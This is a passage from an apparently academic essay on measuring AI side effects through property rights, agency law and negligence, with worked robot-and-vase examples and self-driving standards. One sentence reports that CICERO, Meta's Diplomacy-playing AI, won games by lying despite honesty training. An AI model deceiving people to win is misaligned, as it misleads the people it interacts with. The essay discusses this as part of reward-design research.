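Training taught the model to ask for confirmation before using tools it had practised with, but it asked much less often with unfamiliar ones, apparently because it had tied the habit to the tools' names rather than their effects. Examples of bad actions added nothing to what the model learned from good ones. Of these methods, the confirmation rule comes closest to asking permission. It differs from inaction as a standard because the same deletion is acceptable only if the user confirms it. But the confirmation always comes from the user, even when the agent cancels a meeting that is in several other people's calendars.

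## How property rights could serve as the baseline

Inaction baselines treat an AI as an intruder, so they count any change that follows from its arrival as the AI's doing. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that physical facts alone cannot settle who is intruding on whom. His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm and eat the crops. The damage requires both the cattle and the crops. Restraining the rancher would protect the farmer but harm the rancher, who would have less meat to sell. Most people would still say that the rancher harms the farmer and ask how to restrain him.

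In Coase's figures, one steer destroys 1 ton of crops a year, two destroy 3 tons and three destroy 6, and a ton sells for $1. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, a third steer costs him $3 a year. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer would pay the rancher up to $3 a year to keep two steers instead of three, so keeping the third means giving up that $3. Either way, the rancher keeps the third steer only if it is worth more than $3 a year to him. Coase concluded that if bargaining cost nothing, the herd would be the same size under both rules, and only the direction of payment would change. But the two men can't bargain until they know whether the rancher is liable, because that determines which of them has a right to sell.

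Now suppose that each neighbour uses an AI. The rancher's AI buys a third steer, and the farmer loses another 3 tons of crops. The farmer's AI puts up a fence, which cuts the cattle off from the brook. Neither loss would have happened if the AI responsible had done nothing, so under the inaction baseline each AI has an impact on the other AI's owner. The baseline gives no reason to favour one owner's complaint over the other's, and a court would have to decide between them. The best argument for measuring impact by legal rights is that any judgement about who affected whom already assumes some assignment of rights, and legal rights are at least assigned openly.

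In one of the English cases that Coase collected, a legal right served as the baseline. In 1876 the owners of a house rebuilt it with a much higher wall and stacked timber on the roof. Their neighbour's chimneys, which had worked properly until then, began to smoke whenever he lit a fire. A jury awarded him £40, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. One of the judges held that the neighbour caused the nuisance himself by lighting a coal fire so close to the wall. Coase argued that both sides caused it, since removing either the wall or the fires would have stopped the smoke. The judges could name a single cause only because they took the wall as given, and they did so because its owners had a legal right to build it.

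If a robot had built that wall, an inaction baseline would assign the robot a large impact, because the chimneys would have gone on working if it had done nothing. An entitlement baseline would assign it no impact. That result is hard on the man with the smoky rooms, and Coase's argument does not defend it. He showed that somebody has to assign rights before anyone can say who affected whom, not that courts assign them well. In a later case, a court protected a pub whose cellar had drawn air through a neighbour's well for over forty years, though the man with the chimneys had no right to the air that passed over his roof. Coase thought the doctrine behind this decision "about as relevant as the colour of the judge's eyes" to the economic question of which use of the air was worth more. A designer who takes rights from the law also adopts distinctions like this one, but the AI then works from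 the same assignment of rights as the neighbours and their lawyers, so people have some chance of predicting what it will treat as theirs.

### From rights to a formula

No published source gives a formula for an entitlement baseline, but the idea is simple enough to write down in four steps.

1. List the entitlements that bear on the situation, with the holder of each and what it forbids. Ben's ownership of a vase, for instance, forbids other people to take it or break it.
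2. For each entitlement $e$, check whether the action $a$ does something that $e$ forbids. If it does, the crossing $x_e(a)$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
3. Check whether the holder has agreed. Consent $c_e(a)$ is 1 if the holder has agreed to this action and 0 if not. Nobody else's agreement counts.
4. Give the crossing a weight $w_e$, in the same units as the reward for the task.

The impact of the action is then a sum over the set $E$ of entitlements that belong to anyone other than the AI's principal:

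$$I(a) = \sum_{e \in E} w_e \; x_e(a)\,\big(1 - c_e(a)\big)$$

The AI's reward is the task reward minus $I(a)$. An action has no impact if it crosses no rights, or if every holder whose right it crosses has agreed. If the designer states both the weights and the value of the task in money, the formula needs no separate λ to tune, but someone must decide how much money a task such as moving a box is worth.

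The first step takes the most work. Coase pointed out that a landowner has a right to do a limited list of things with a piece of ground, rather than possessing the ground itself. Other people may have rights over the same ground, such as a right to walk across it. An entry for Ben's garden would therefore have to record who may enter, who may not, and which of Ben's plans for it his neighbours could stop.

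Entitlements are an unusual baseline because they restrict what people may do instead of describing a state of the world. They also change hands when their holders agree. Suppose that Ben's vase ends the day on a shelf in Ann's kitchen. If Ann's robot bought it from Ben, the robot's impact is zero. If the robot took it while Ben was out, the impact is the full weight. We could not tell these cases apart by comparing physical states, because they differ only in how the vase got there. The formula is therefore more like a constraint on conduct, with a penalty for each violation, than a reference state.

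*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* notes that constraints work well if designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but calls them too inflexible as a general criterion for avoiding side effects. A constraint against making the starting state unreachable would forbid a robot to break eggs for an omelette, no matter how high the reward. A penalty would let a large enough reward outweigh the broken eggs. If property rights are the baseline, the first question is who owns the eggs. If Ann owns them and ordered the omelette, the robot crosses nobody else's right by breaking them, so there is nothing for the reward to outweigh. If Ben owns them, breaking them crosses his right, even though the omelette is the same.

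Adding the terms in the formula may be a mistake, because the parts of a thing often depend on each other. In *Entitlements to Things in a Complex World*, the property scholar Henry Smith (2023) criticises lawyers and economists, including Coase, for treating ownership as a bundle of separate rights whose effects simply add up. For example, Ben's pair of shoes might be worth 100 and a single shoe almost nothing. If each shoe has a weight of 50, a robot that ruins one shoe loses 50, while Ben loses almost 100. If each has a weight of 100, a robot that ruins both loses 200, while Ben loses 100.

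Smith's own theory suggests a repair, because he argues that these connections are dense within a thing and sparse between things. The moisture, nutrients and sunlight of a field constantly affect one another's value, while the uses of neighbouring fields affect each other mostly through a few channels such as smell and noise. A measure could therefore assign weights to whole things, such as a field or a pair of shoes, and add only across things. It would still be wrong where separate things depend on each other, as a lock and its only key do.

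Smith also describes ownership as including a broad right to exclude, which protects a range of uses that nobody has to specify. This is useful to a designer because an entitlement baseline doesn't need a set of goals, as attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward do. Ben can decide whether to use the vase for flowers or for umbrellas, and the robot only has to know that it is his.

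### What sets the weight

The list of entitlements does not include weights. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) is the most useful guide to setting them. It separates who has an entitlement from how the law protects it. The state has to decide who has the entitlement whenever people's interests conflict, since otherwise the stronger party wins. It can then protect the entitlement with a property rule, protect it with a liability rule, or make it inalienable.

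A property rule lets someone take an entitlement only by buying it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. The state decides who starts with the entitlement and lets the parties set its value. In the formula, consent reduces the penalty to zero, and without consent the weight has to exceed anything the AI could gain from the crossing.

A liability rule lets someone take or destroy the entitlement if they pay a value set by a court or another public body, even if the holder would have asked for more. The weight is then the assessed loss.

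Inalienability means the holder may not sell at all, or may sell only under certain conditions. The consent term then drops out of the formula, because $c_e$ is 0 whatever the holder says. Calabresi and Melamed give the examples of selling oneself into slavery and selling a kidney. An AI that treated every "yes" as valid consent would get these cases wrong, along with their more ordinary example of a homeowner who agrees to sell the house while drunk.

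Most entitlements have more than one kind of protection. A property rule protects a house against a private buyer, while a liability rule protects it against a government that wants the land for a road. The weight therefore depends on the situation as much as on the thing. Calabresi and Melamed describe four rules that could govern a factory whose smoke drifts over a neighbour, and the formula would score the same smoke differently under each.

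| Legal rule | Impact of the smoke |
|---|---|
| The neighbour may forbid the smoke | More than the factory gains by it |
| The neighbour may claim damages | The assessed damage |
| The factory may emit smoke freely | None |
| The neighbour may stop the smoke by compensating the factory | None, unless the factory carries on after the neighbour has paid |

Property rules may respect the holder's wishes better, but liability rules allow some beneficial transfers that bargaining would block. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a piece of land that 1,000 people own in equal parcels. Each owner values a parcel at $8,000, so the whole is worth $8 million to them. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay $100 each, or $10 million in all, to have a park there. Everyone could gain from the sale, but each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, and if enough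 of them do, there will be no park. Under a liability rule, a public authority can avoid this by taking the land at a price it sets.

Accidents are the other main example. Under a property rule, drivers would first have to find everyone they might injure and buy the right to injure them. Similarly, a delivery robot could never make deliveries if it needed prior consent from every pedestrian it might bump into.

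### Ben's vase

Each inaction baseline fails in at least one of two cases, and a worked example can test the formula on both. In the example, the robot works for Ann, Ben's vase is worth 200, and one point of reward equals one unit of money. A liability rule protects the vase, so the weight is Ben's actual loss.

In the first case, the vase is on the conveyor belt and Ben has asked for the robot to rescue it. The robot would normally need permission to lift someone else's vase, but Ben's request grants that permission, so the penalty is zero and the robot collects its reward. If the robot then puts the vase back on the belt, which Ben's request did not cover, the vase breaks and Ben and the robot each lose 200. Under the inaction baseline, the robot would gain 200 by putting the vase back.

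Working out Ben's loss also means comparing his position now with the position he would have been in without the wrong. The wrong is putting the vase back on the belt, so the comparison starts after the rescue, when Ben had an intact vase. If it started before the rescue, Ben would appear to have lost nothing, and the robot could put the vase back without a penalty. A legal baseline therefore still uses a hypothetical world, but a narrower one that branches off at the wrongful act.

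In the second case, the robot opens the front door on its way to the shop, and Ben's vase stands in the hall. Opening the door doesn't violate Ben's rights. But if the robot leaves it open and the wind breaks the vase, Ben loses 200 and so does the robot, assuming that leaving the door open was careless enough for tort law to require compensation. Closing the door would take time worth 2 points to the robot, leaving it 198 points better off than if the vase broke. If the chance of breakage is $p$, the robot's expected loss from leaving the door open is $200p$, so it does better to close the door whenever $p$ is above 1%.

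Lindner and colleagues note that the stepwise penalty is fixed once the robot has opened the door. Damages for actual loss are owed only if a loss occurs, so the robot can still avoid them after opening the door by preventing the loss. This makes desirable offsetting worthwhile.

Krakovna and colleagues wanted the task reward to separate effects an agent should undo from those it should leave alone. Here, the separation depends on what the owner asked for and agreed to. Ben asked for the vase to survive the belt, and he never agreed to lose it to the wind. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and the owner wants the vase intact in both, so any measure that simply protected vases would also pass.

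The formula fails in a third case. Ann has an urgent job, and the robot can earn an extra 250 for her by going straight through Ben's vase. Damages are 200, so the robot comes out 50 ahead and breaks the vase, as it would for any gain above 200. The table shows how the robot's total changes with each choice, assuming for simplicity that the wind is certain to break the vase if the door stays open. Both inaction measures subtract 200 whenever the vase ends up in a different condition, better or worse, from its condition in the comparison world. The inaction baseline subtracts this once, at the end, while the stepwise baseline subtracts it for each action that changes what happens to the vase.

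| The robot's choice | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline | Entitlement baseline with damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the rescued vase back on the belt | +200 | −200 | −200 |
| Close the door behind it | +198 | −202 | +198 |
| Break the vase to gain 250 | +50 | +50 | +50 |

Only the entitlement baseline has the right sign in both of the first two rows. In the last row, all three baselines allow the robot to break the vase.

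### When paying is not enough

Some economists would see nothing wrong with the last row. *Rethinking the Theory of Legal Rights* (Coleman and Kraus, 1986) describes how a liability rule lets people who value an entitlement more than its holder does compel a transfer and pay damages. The entitlement then ends up with the person who values it most, as it would if the two could bargain without transaction costs. If the vase is worth 200 to Ben and its destruction is worth 250 to Ann, she could pay him 225 and both would be better off.

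The 200 points match the vase's market price, but Ben may value it at more. Calabresi and Melamed describe an owner who says his land is worth $12,000 to him, although several neighbours have sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing or he may be attached to the place, and no court can reliably tell which. If Ben would not have sold the vase for less than 300, the robot has destroyed something worth 300 in order to gain 250. Its willingness to lose 200 points therefore doesn't show which of the two cares more.

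Coase complained that economists treated a tax on harm and a duty to compensate as the same thing, although the victim receives the money only under a duty to compensate. A penalty in a reward function works like the tax, because the robot's score falls by 200 and Ben gets nothing. Ben has the protection of a real liability rule only if Ann pays him whenever her robot's score falls.

Coase had another objection to such taxes. Suppose a factory causes $100 of smoke damage a year and could prevent it with a device that costs $90, while the residents could avoid it for $40, for instance by moving. A tax equal to the damage leads the factory to buy the device, which costs $50 more than necessary. A penalty that falls only on the AI has the same fault, since it leads the robot to take a long detour around a vase that Ben could move in a second. But the formula includes consent, so the robot can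 take the easier option of asking Ben to move the vase.

The remedy for the last row of the table is a property rule. Calabresi and Melamed discuss why the law does not simply charge a robber the value of the thing stolen. One reason is that thieves often escape. If Ann's overseers notice only half of the robot's breakages, a penalty of 200 averages 100 per breakage, and they would have to double it to 400 to get the intended effect. But Calabresi and Melamed think the penalty should exceed the damage even if every thief were caught. If anyone could take things and pay for them afterwards, owners could no longer refuse to sell, and there would be no property rules left. The law therefore adds what they call an "undefinable kicker" to each penalty.

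A designer would have to put a number on the "undefinable" kicker. A fixed addition of 100 raises the penalty for breaking the vase to 300, but the robot will still break it for a gain of 350. Disgorgement would set the penalty equal to whatever the robot gained, so breaking the vase would net zero, and any small addition would make it a loss. Boeglin suggests something similar for CICERO, an AI that Meta trained to play the board game Diplomacy. Meta had trained it to be honest, but it won games by lying. Boeglin argues that it might have remained honest if wins by deception had earned no reward. However, a penalty that grows with the gain can never be outweighed, so it is in effect a constraint and just as inflexible.

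Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give a case in which that inflexibility would be terrible. The robot's boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need. In their version, nobody cares about broken vases, but if Ben does care about his, a strict property rule makes the patients wait while the robot looks for him. They add a second case in which the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and hinder their recovery. No market price would capture that loss, and many who would feel it do not own the vase.

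Different crossings can call for different rules. Calabresi and Melamed treat a thief differently from a careless driver because the thief knew what he was going to take and from whom, so he could have negotiated, while the driver knew only that he was going to drive. Their reasoning extends to robots fairly well. A robot that has seen the vase and plans to go through it is in the thief's position, at least if Ben can be reached, so the property rule should apply. A robot whose arm slips is in the driver's position, so the liability rule should apply and the robot should be charged the assessed loss. If the patients are waiting and nobody can find Ben, the robot can't negotiate even though it knows whose vase it is, so a liability rule again makes more sense.

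AI systems also change how hard it is to negotiate. Much of the case for liability rules, which let someone act first and pay later, depends on the difficulty of finding people and agreeing on a price. A software agent can send a message instantly and easily wait for the answer, so it has less justification than a human for acting before reaching an agreement. This wouldn't help with people who hold out for a higher price, and they might become more common if asking took no effort.

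### When the vase belongs to the principal

The formula counts only the entitlements of people other than the principal. If the vase is Ann's own, breaking it violates no third party's rights, so the impact is zero. In the three cases of the table, the robot would lose nothing by putting the rescued vase back on the belt, would leave the front door open to save 2 points, and would go through the vase for any gain, however small. A household robot spends most of its time among its owner's things, so the formula misses much of what the research on side effects set out to prevent.

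The obvious fix is to add Ann's entitlements to the sum. But to calculate the consent term, the robot then has to work out how much Ann agreed to when she asked it to do something in her house. If her order counts as consent to everything that follows from it, adding her entitlements doesn't close the gap. If it counts as consent only to what she mentioned, the robot may not use her electricity or open her doors.

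Agency law, which governs people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals), addresses the same problem. Boeglin explains that an agent has authority to do what it can reasonably infer the principal wants, given what the principal has said and what the agent knows or should know. That authority covers acts that usually accompany the task or are reasonably necessary for it, and there are limits on how the agent may use the principal's resources. The authority can extend further in an emergency, and the principal can approve an act afterwards. Ann's robot is not legally her agent, but its developers could train it to apply these rules.

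The test gives sensible results in the easy cases when applied to the consent term. Breaking Ann's eggs is necessary for her omelette, so it is within the robot's authority. Breaking her vase on the way across the room is neither necessary nor usual, since the robot can walk round it. If she has ordered the robot to save the vase from the belt, putting it back would defeat the purpose of the order. She can't have wanted an open door that lets in the wind either. If authority replaces express consent, the robot has the same incentives in the belt and door cases as it did when the vase was Ben's.

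In the case of the urgent job, the right result depends on who owns the vase. Ben's agreement matters if the vase is his, because he suffers the loss while Ann gains 250. If the vase is Ann's, the gain and the loss are both hers, and a robot that sacrifices a vase worth 200 to earn her 250 has probably done what she would have wanted. A liability rule therefore suits the principal's own property better than a stranger's. Ann also has authority only over her own property. Boeglin notes that agents have no obligation to commit crimes or torts for their principals, so an order from Ann cannot replace Ben's consent.

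Contract law reaches a similar result through implied terms, terms that a court reads into an agreement although nobody wrote them down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine hiring a person to carry the boxes under a contract that pays per box and does not mention vases. The carrier will walk round the vase anyway, because she expects to lose something if she breaks it, whether part of her pay, her job, her reputation or her peace of mind. She knows what the people around her would punish, so she also knows when a vase doesn't matter. Boeglin stresses that the implied term of reasonableness differs from what people ordinarily do. Courts have found common practices unreasonable, and have blamed people for omitting precautions that their profession had not yet adopted.

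These repairs take away part of the entitlement baseline's appeal, which was that the robot did not have to guess what anyone wanted. It could leave Ben's vase alone because the vase was Ben's. With Ann's vase, the robot has to infer her wishes from a short instruction and some background knowledge, which is close to the problem that made reward functions hard to write. The robot can use past cases on authority and reasonableness to make a better-informed guess, but it still has to guess. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think building a community's norms into an AI in advance is as impossible as writing a complete contract, and they want systems that can predict how the community would judge an act.

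Their paper also describes another way to protect Ann's property, drawn from the economics of ownership. When a contract cannot cover everything, somebody needs the authority to decide the matters it leaves out. Sometimes the best arrangement is to sell the business to the agent, who then bears the cost of her own carelessness. The equivalent for an AI is a reward that reflects the wider results of its work. Ann's robot would earn points for the state of her whole household instead of for boxes. This would make it careful with her vase, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe such a reward as equivalent to giving the robot the true human utility function, which nobody knows how to write.

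The economics does imply that when its instructions don't cover a case, the robot should ask the owner of the thing at stake, who may not be the person who gave the order. Confirmation rules for language-model agents usually send the question to the user. If Ann is the user, she can answer for her own vase but not for Ben's.

Agency law requires an agent to seek clarification when it should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations, and the weights can be used to estimate roughly when this is worthwhile. Suppose that an old vase of Ann's stands next to her rubbish. Going straight through the vase instead of round it would save the robot 2 points, asking her first would lose it 1, and breaking the vase would lose it 200 if she turns out to want it. The robot should go through only if it thinks the chance that she wants the vase is below about 0.5%. Above 50%, it should go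 round without asking, and anywhere in between it should ask. Because that range is wide, an assistant that followed the rule would ask a great many questions. Boeglin thinks that checking every consequential decision with the user may be wise for an early product but will be untenable in the long run if assistants are to be useful.

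## Reasonable care and the counterfactuals inside tort law

A delivery robot can ask Ben before it moves his vase, but it can't ask everyone who might be standing round the next corner. Almost any ordinary activity puts strangers at some risk, and property lines give little guidance on how much is acceptable. If a pedestrian's rights were violated only by a collision, a robot that raced round blind corners would count as having no impact until it hit someone. Tort law allows people to put others at risk as long as they take reasonable care, which means acting as a careful person would be expected to act in the circumstances.

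A person can be careless in how they use their own land. In the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack at the edge of his property. As Rane recounts in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), his neighbour repeatedly warned him about fire, and he replied that he would chance it. The hay caught fire and destroyed the neighbour's cottages. The man argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence. By that standard, an AI with a poor understanding of fire would not be excused for acting sensibly on its mistaken beliefs.

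### When a precaution is owed

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists four elements of a claim for negligence, the tort of careless harm: duty, breach, causation and injury. The owner of the haystack owed his neighbour a duty of care, which courts now tend to treat as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks. He breached that duty by ignoring the warnings, the breach caused the fire to spread, and the neighbour lost his cottages. A claim needs all four elements, so a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody owes no damages, though he may get a ticket.

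A designer could penalise the robot for every careless act, even one that injures nobody, by an amount equal to the loss the act risked. Courts wait for an injury because their job is to compensate somebody, but a penalty in training is meant to change behaviour, and collisions may be too rare for the robot to learn from.

The best-known test for breach comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of an accident, $P$, multiplied by the loss it would cause, $L$. Omitting the precaution is careless if

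$$B < P \times L$$

The robot that closed the front door whenever the vase had more than a 1% chance of breaking was already following this rule.

When several precautions are available, $P$ is the amount by which each further precaution reduces the probability of an accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that a collision at a blind corner would injure a pedestrian, causing a loss of 20,000.

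| Precaution at the corner | Cost | Chance of a collision | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Slow down | 1 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Stop and look | 2.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

Slowing down costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by 1.6, so the robot owes the pedestrian that precaution. It does not owe the pedestrian a full stop, because stopping would cost another 1.5 and reduce the expected loss by only another 0.2. A robot that slows down has taken reasonable care, and the law lets it impose the remaining expected loss of 0.4 on people at the corner.

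A robot that lost points for every collision, careful or not, would also slow down, because that minimizes its total expected loss. The two rules differ in whether the robot goes out at all. If each corner brings it 1.2 points of reward, a robot liable for every collision expects to lose 0.2 points per corner, so it stays at home. Under negligence, it expects to gain 0.2 points per corner, so it goes out. Staying at home is a mistake if the deliveries benefit other people in ways the reward doesn't count. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main form of liability for AI developers partly because it is more sensitive to the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders.

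In Hand's formula, $B$ is the burden of a particular precaution. The value of a robot's deliveries therefore does not excuse its failure to slow down when the burden of doing so was 1 point. The deliveries' total value matters only if the one effective precaution is to stop making them. Developers could abuse the formula by ignoring this limit. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars dispute the formula, and that developers could argue that AI agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison.

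As Boeglin stressed, common practice does not settle what is reasonable. Rane points out that the average person may occasionally text while driving, but the reasonable person would not. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a tugboat case in which the availability of radio receivers created a duty to listen for weather warnings, although this was not the industry's custom. Many precautions, such as checking a forecast or rereading an instruction, are easier for software than for people, so a careful AI may have a duty to take precautions that nobody would expect of a busy human.

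It is less clear whether greater ability in general raises the standard. Choi says the law holds professional racing drivers and newly licensed teenagers to the same standard, while *Operational Agency*, citing an authoritative American summary of tort law, says that people with superior skill or knowledge must take correspondingly more care. The designer of a machine that sees in every direction at once would have to choose between these two views.

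### The careful driver

An inaction baseline compares a self-driving car with one that nobody is steering, while negligence law compares it with one driven carefully. The passenger's coffee wouldn't spill with a careful driver, so under the second comparison spilling it counts as a side effect.

No published source writes this in the notation of the inaction baselines, but it is a small change. Let $T_c$ stand for one step of the world during which the AI does what a careful person would do in its place. If the AI was first careless at step $k$, the baseline state at a later step $t$ is

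$$b_t = T_c^{\,t-k}(s_k)$$

The formula's usefulness depends on how well $T_c$ is defined, and driving is the one activity for which engineers and legislators have tried hard to define it.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) expressed the duty of care mathematically in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They rejected a stricter reading of the duty, that "our actions should not affect other road users", which is close to an inaction baseline. A car that followed this rule could change lanes only into a gap so large that nobody else had to adjust, and it would block traffic. They also ruled out a guarantee against all accidents, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing to stop one of them from hitting it.

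RSS instead formalises five rules of common sense: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others have not given it, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. For the first rule, the safe distance behind another car is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}},\; 0\right\}$$

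Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers in that time if it accelerates at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$. The third is its stopping distance if it then brakes at only $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The last is the front car's stopping distance if it brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$.

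In an invented example, two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4, while the front car brakes at 8. The safe distance is about 79 metres. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, closer to a human driver's, it is about 127 metres. So in this model a machine's faster reactions let it follow more closely, which is a gain in convenience rather than safety.

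If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must brake once its response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the one in front, so long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. The proof works because every collision begins with an unsafe gap, and responding correctly at that moment prevents the collision. The car therefore doesn't have to trace the distant consequences of each action, whereas impact measures use rollouts to do so. If every driver followed the rules, nobody would crash, so whoever failed to respond properly is responsible for a crash.

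Someone still has to judge what is reasonable when setting the model's parameters. In the same example, a car that assumed the one ahead could stop instantly would need a gap of about 135 metres, the same as it would leave behind a stationary car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters. The rules also need exceptions. For example, a car that rolls backwards down a hill into the one behind it is at fault, even though the other car has, in a sense, hit it from behind. Researchers still use the model. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) calls it well known and builds on its definitions.

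Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may qualify as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally by itself. Ministers must publish principles for judging safety, which aim to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer than they would be without such vehicles. The first aim sets a standard for how a car drives, while the second is a kind of inaction baseline for judging whether introducing the whole fleet was a good idea.

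In June 2026, the Department for Transport published draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft treats the careful and competent driver as a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. Its ten principles include obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards, driving predictably and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. Under the draft, any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the rules. According to the same document, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete reference, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

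The department decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than humans. Too few self-driving vehicles are on British roads to produce significant results, the collision records have gaps, and the figures would be available only after a car had received permission to drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had calculated that, because human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, it would take some 30 million miles to check that a car matches them. Showing that it is a thousand times safer would take 30 billion miles, and any change to the software would restart the count.

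None of this is fully in force yet. The British principles were still a draft when MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November 2026 (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*). A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025) puts full implementation of the Act in the second half of 2027. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted international rules that also require a self-driving system to match or exceed a competent human driver. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) gives their expected start as about a month away, while the British consultation had put it in early 2027.

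### Careful compared with whom?

A careful human driver is a usable reference for a self-driving car because humans also drive. That standard may be too low for an AI that does a job better than people, and if the job is new, there may be no human to compare it with. *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis 2025, *Vanderbilt Law Review*) proposes comparing an AI with both humans and other algorithms. The AI would be negligent if its injury rate were higher than the combined rate for all the humans and machines that do the same thing.

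Suppose humans drive 900 million miles a year with 4 crashes per million miles, and AIs drive 100 million with 1 crash per million. The combined rate is 3.7, so a new AI with 2 crashes per million miles is reasonable. Once AIs drive 900 million miles and humans 100 million, the combined rate falls to 1.3, and the same AI is negligent. Diamantis counts it as an advantage that the standard rises this way, and that the test works even where few algorithms exist. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that nobody has to inspect the AI's inner workings to apply the test.

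The average includes the drunk and distracted drivers whom the British draft leaves out, so the hybrid test may be easier to pass while humans do most of the driving. The bigger problem for an impact measure is that a crash rate describes a system's overall record rather than any single action. A car with an excellent record might still run over a pedestrian whom any attentive driver would have seen. Under Diamantis's test, the car would count as reasonable, and a designer couldn't use the test to tell which of the car's actions to penalise.

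Ramakrishnan calls the choice of comparison the baseline problem and doubts that statistics can solve it. One of his examples is a model that nearly all competent doctors use to diagnose an illness. If courts judge the model by those doctors' error rate, they compare it with itself and can never find it negligent. Another example is a general assistant that runs a smart home and malfunctions, burning the house down. No human does that job, and if the comparison is with other AI systems, someone has to decide whether those systems must share its architecture, computing power, kind of work or surrounding software. Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to choose.

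Ramakrishnan's solution is to judge the developer. He imagines a model that tells someone a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer supplied an unreliable database. The model may have taken all due care and the person is still poisoned, so he asks whether the developer was careless. He accepts that developers may sensibly train models to take reasonable care, but he regards that training as part of the developers' own duty. *Acting with AI* (2026) also looks at the developer's work. Under its "Reasonable Agent Standard", an agent is reasonable if its design forces it to keep planning with its user, so that a single permission at setup does not cover everything it does later.

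These answers concern whom to sue, but an impact measure has to score the robot's own conduct. Ramakrishnan's objections therefore apply much more to statistical standards than to Hand's comparison of burdens and risks. We can ask whether the home assistant ignored an easy way to prevent a fire without finding others who run homes to compare it with. But somebody has to estimate the probability of a fire and the loss it would cause, and if the robot makes both estimates itself, it may get them wrong in the same way as the man with the haystack did.

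### What would have happened otherwise

After finding that someone was careless, a court has to decide whether the carelessness caused the injury. Under the usual test, but-for causation, the injury must be one that would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This kind of hypothetical comparison causes serious problems for impact measures. The breakfast of apricots that swung an election was a but-for cause of the result. Choi describes a second requirement, proximate cause, which excludes consequences that are too remote or unforeseeable. It would excuse a cook who couldn't have foreseen the result. An AI that predicted the result might lose that excuse, but the breakfast still infringes no entitlement, because the losing candidate has no legal right to anyone's vote.

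The but-for test can also miss real harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a military drone that has to choose whether to bomb a camp it has not clearly identified. It bombs the camp, which turns out to hold refugees whom nearby rebels were about to kill. The refugees would have died anyway, so the drone made no difference to them under either the but-for test or the inaction baseline, but most people would say that it harmed them.

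Beckers and colleagues define harm in a way that catches such cases. Each outcome $o$ has a utility $u(o)$ for the person concerned, from 0 to 1, and there is a default level of welfare, $d$. An action harms the person if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse than the default: $u(o) < d$.
2. There is an alternative action such that doing the first rather than the second caused this outcome rather than a better one.

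The second condition uses a broader idea of causation than the but-for test, because it lets the analyst change the action while holding some other facts as they actually were. In the drone's case, the rebels did not kill the refugees. With that fact held fixed, the refugees would have lived if the drone had not fired. The harm is strict if the person would also have been no worse off under the alternative action with nothing held fixed.

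Their main example is another car, which detects a stationary vehicle 8 seconds ahead on a highway. Its driver would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. His utility is 0.5, compared with 0 if the car had done nothing and hit the vehicle, and 1 if he had escaped injury. The default utility is 1. If we hold fixed that the car did not hit the vehicle, he would have been uninjured had it not steered into the fence. Steering into the fence therefore caused his injury, and the car harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because without the swerve it would have hit the vehicle and his utility would have been 0. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the harm was justified.

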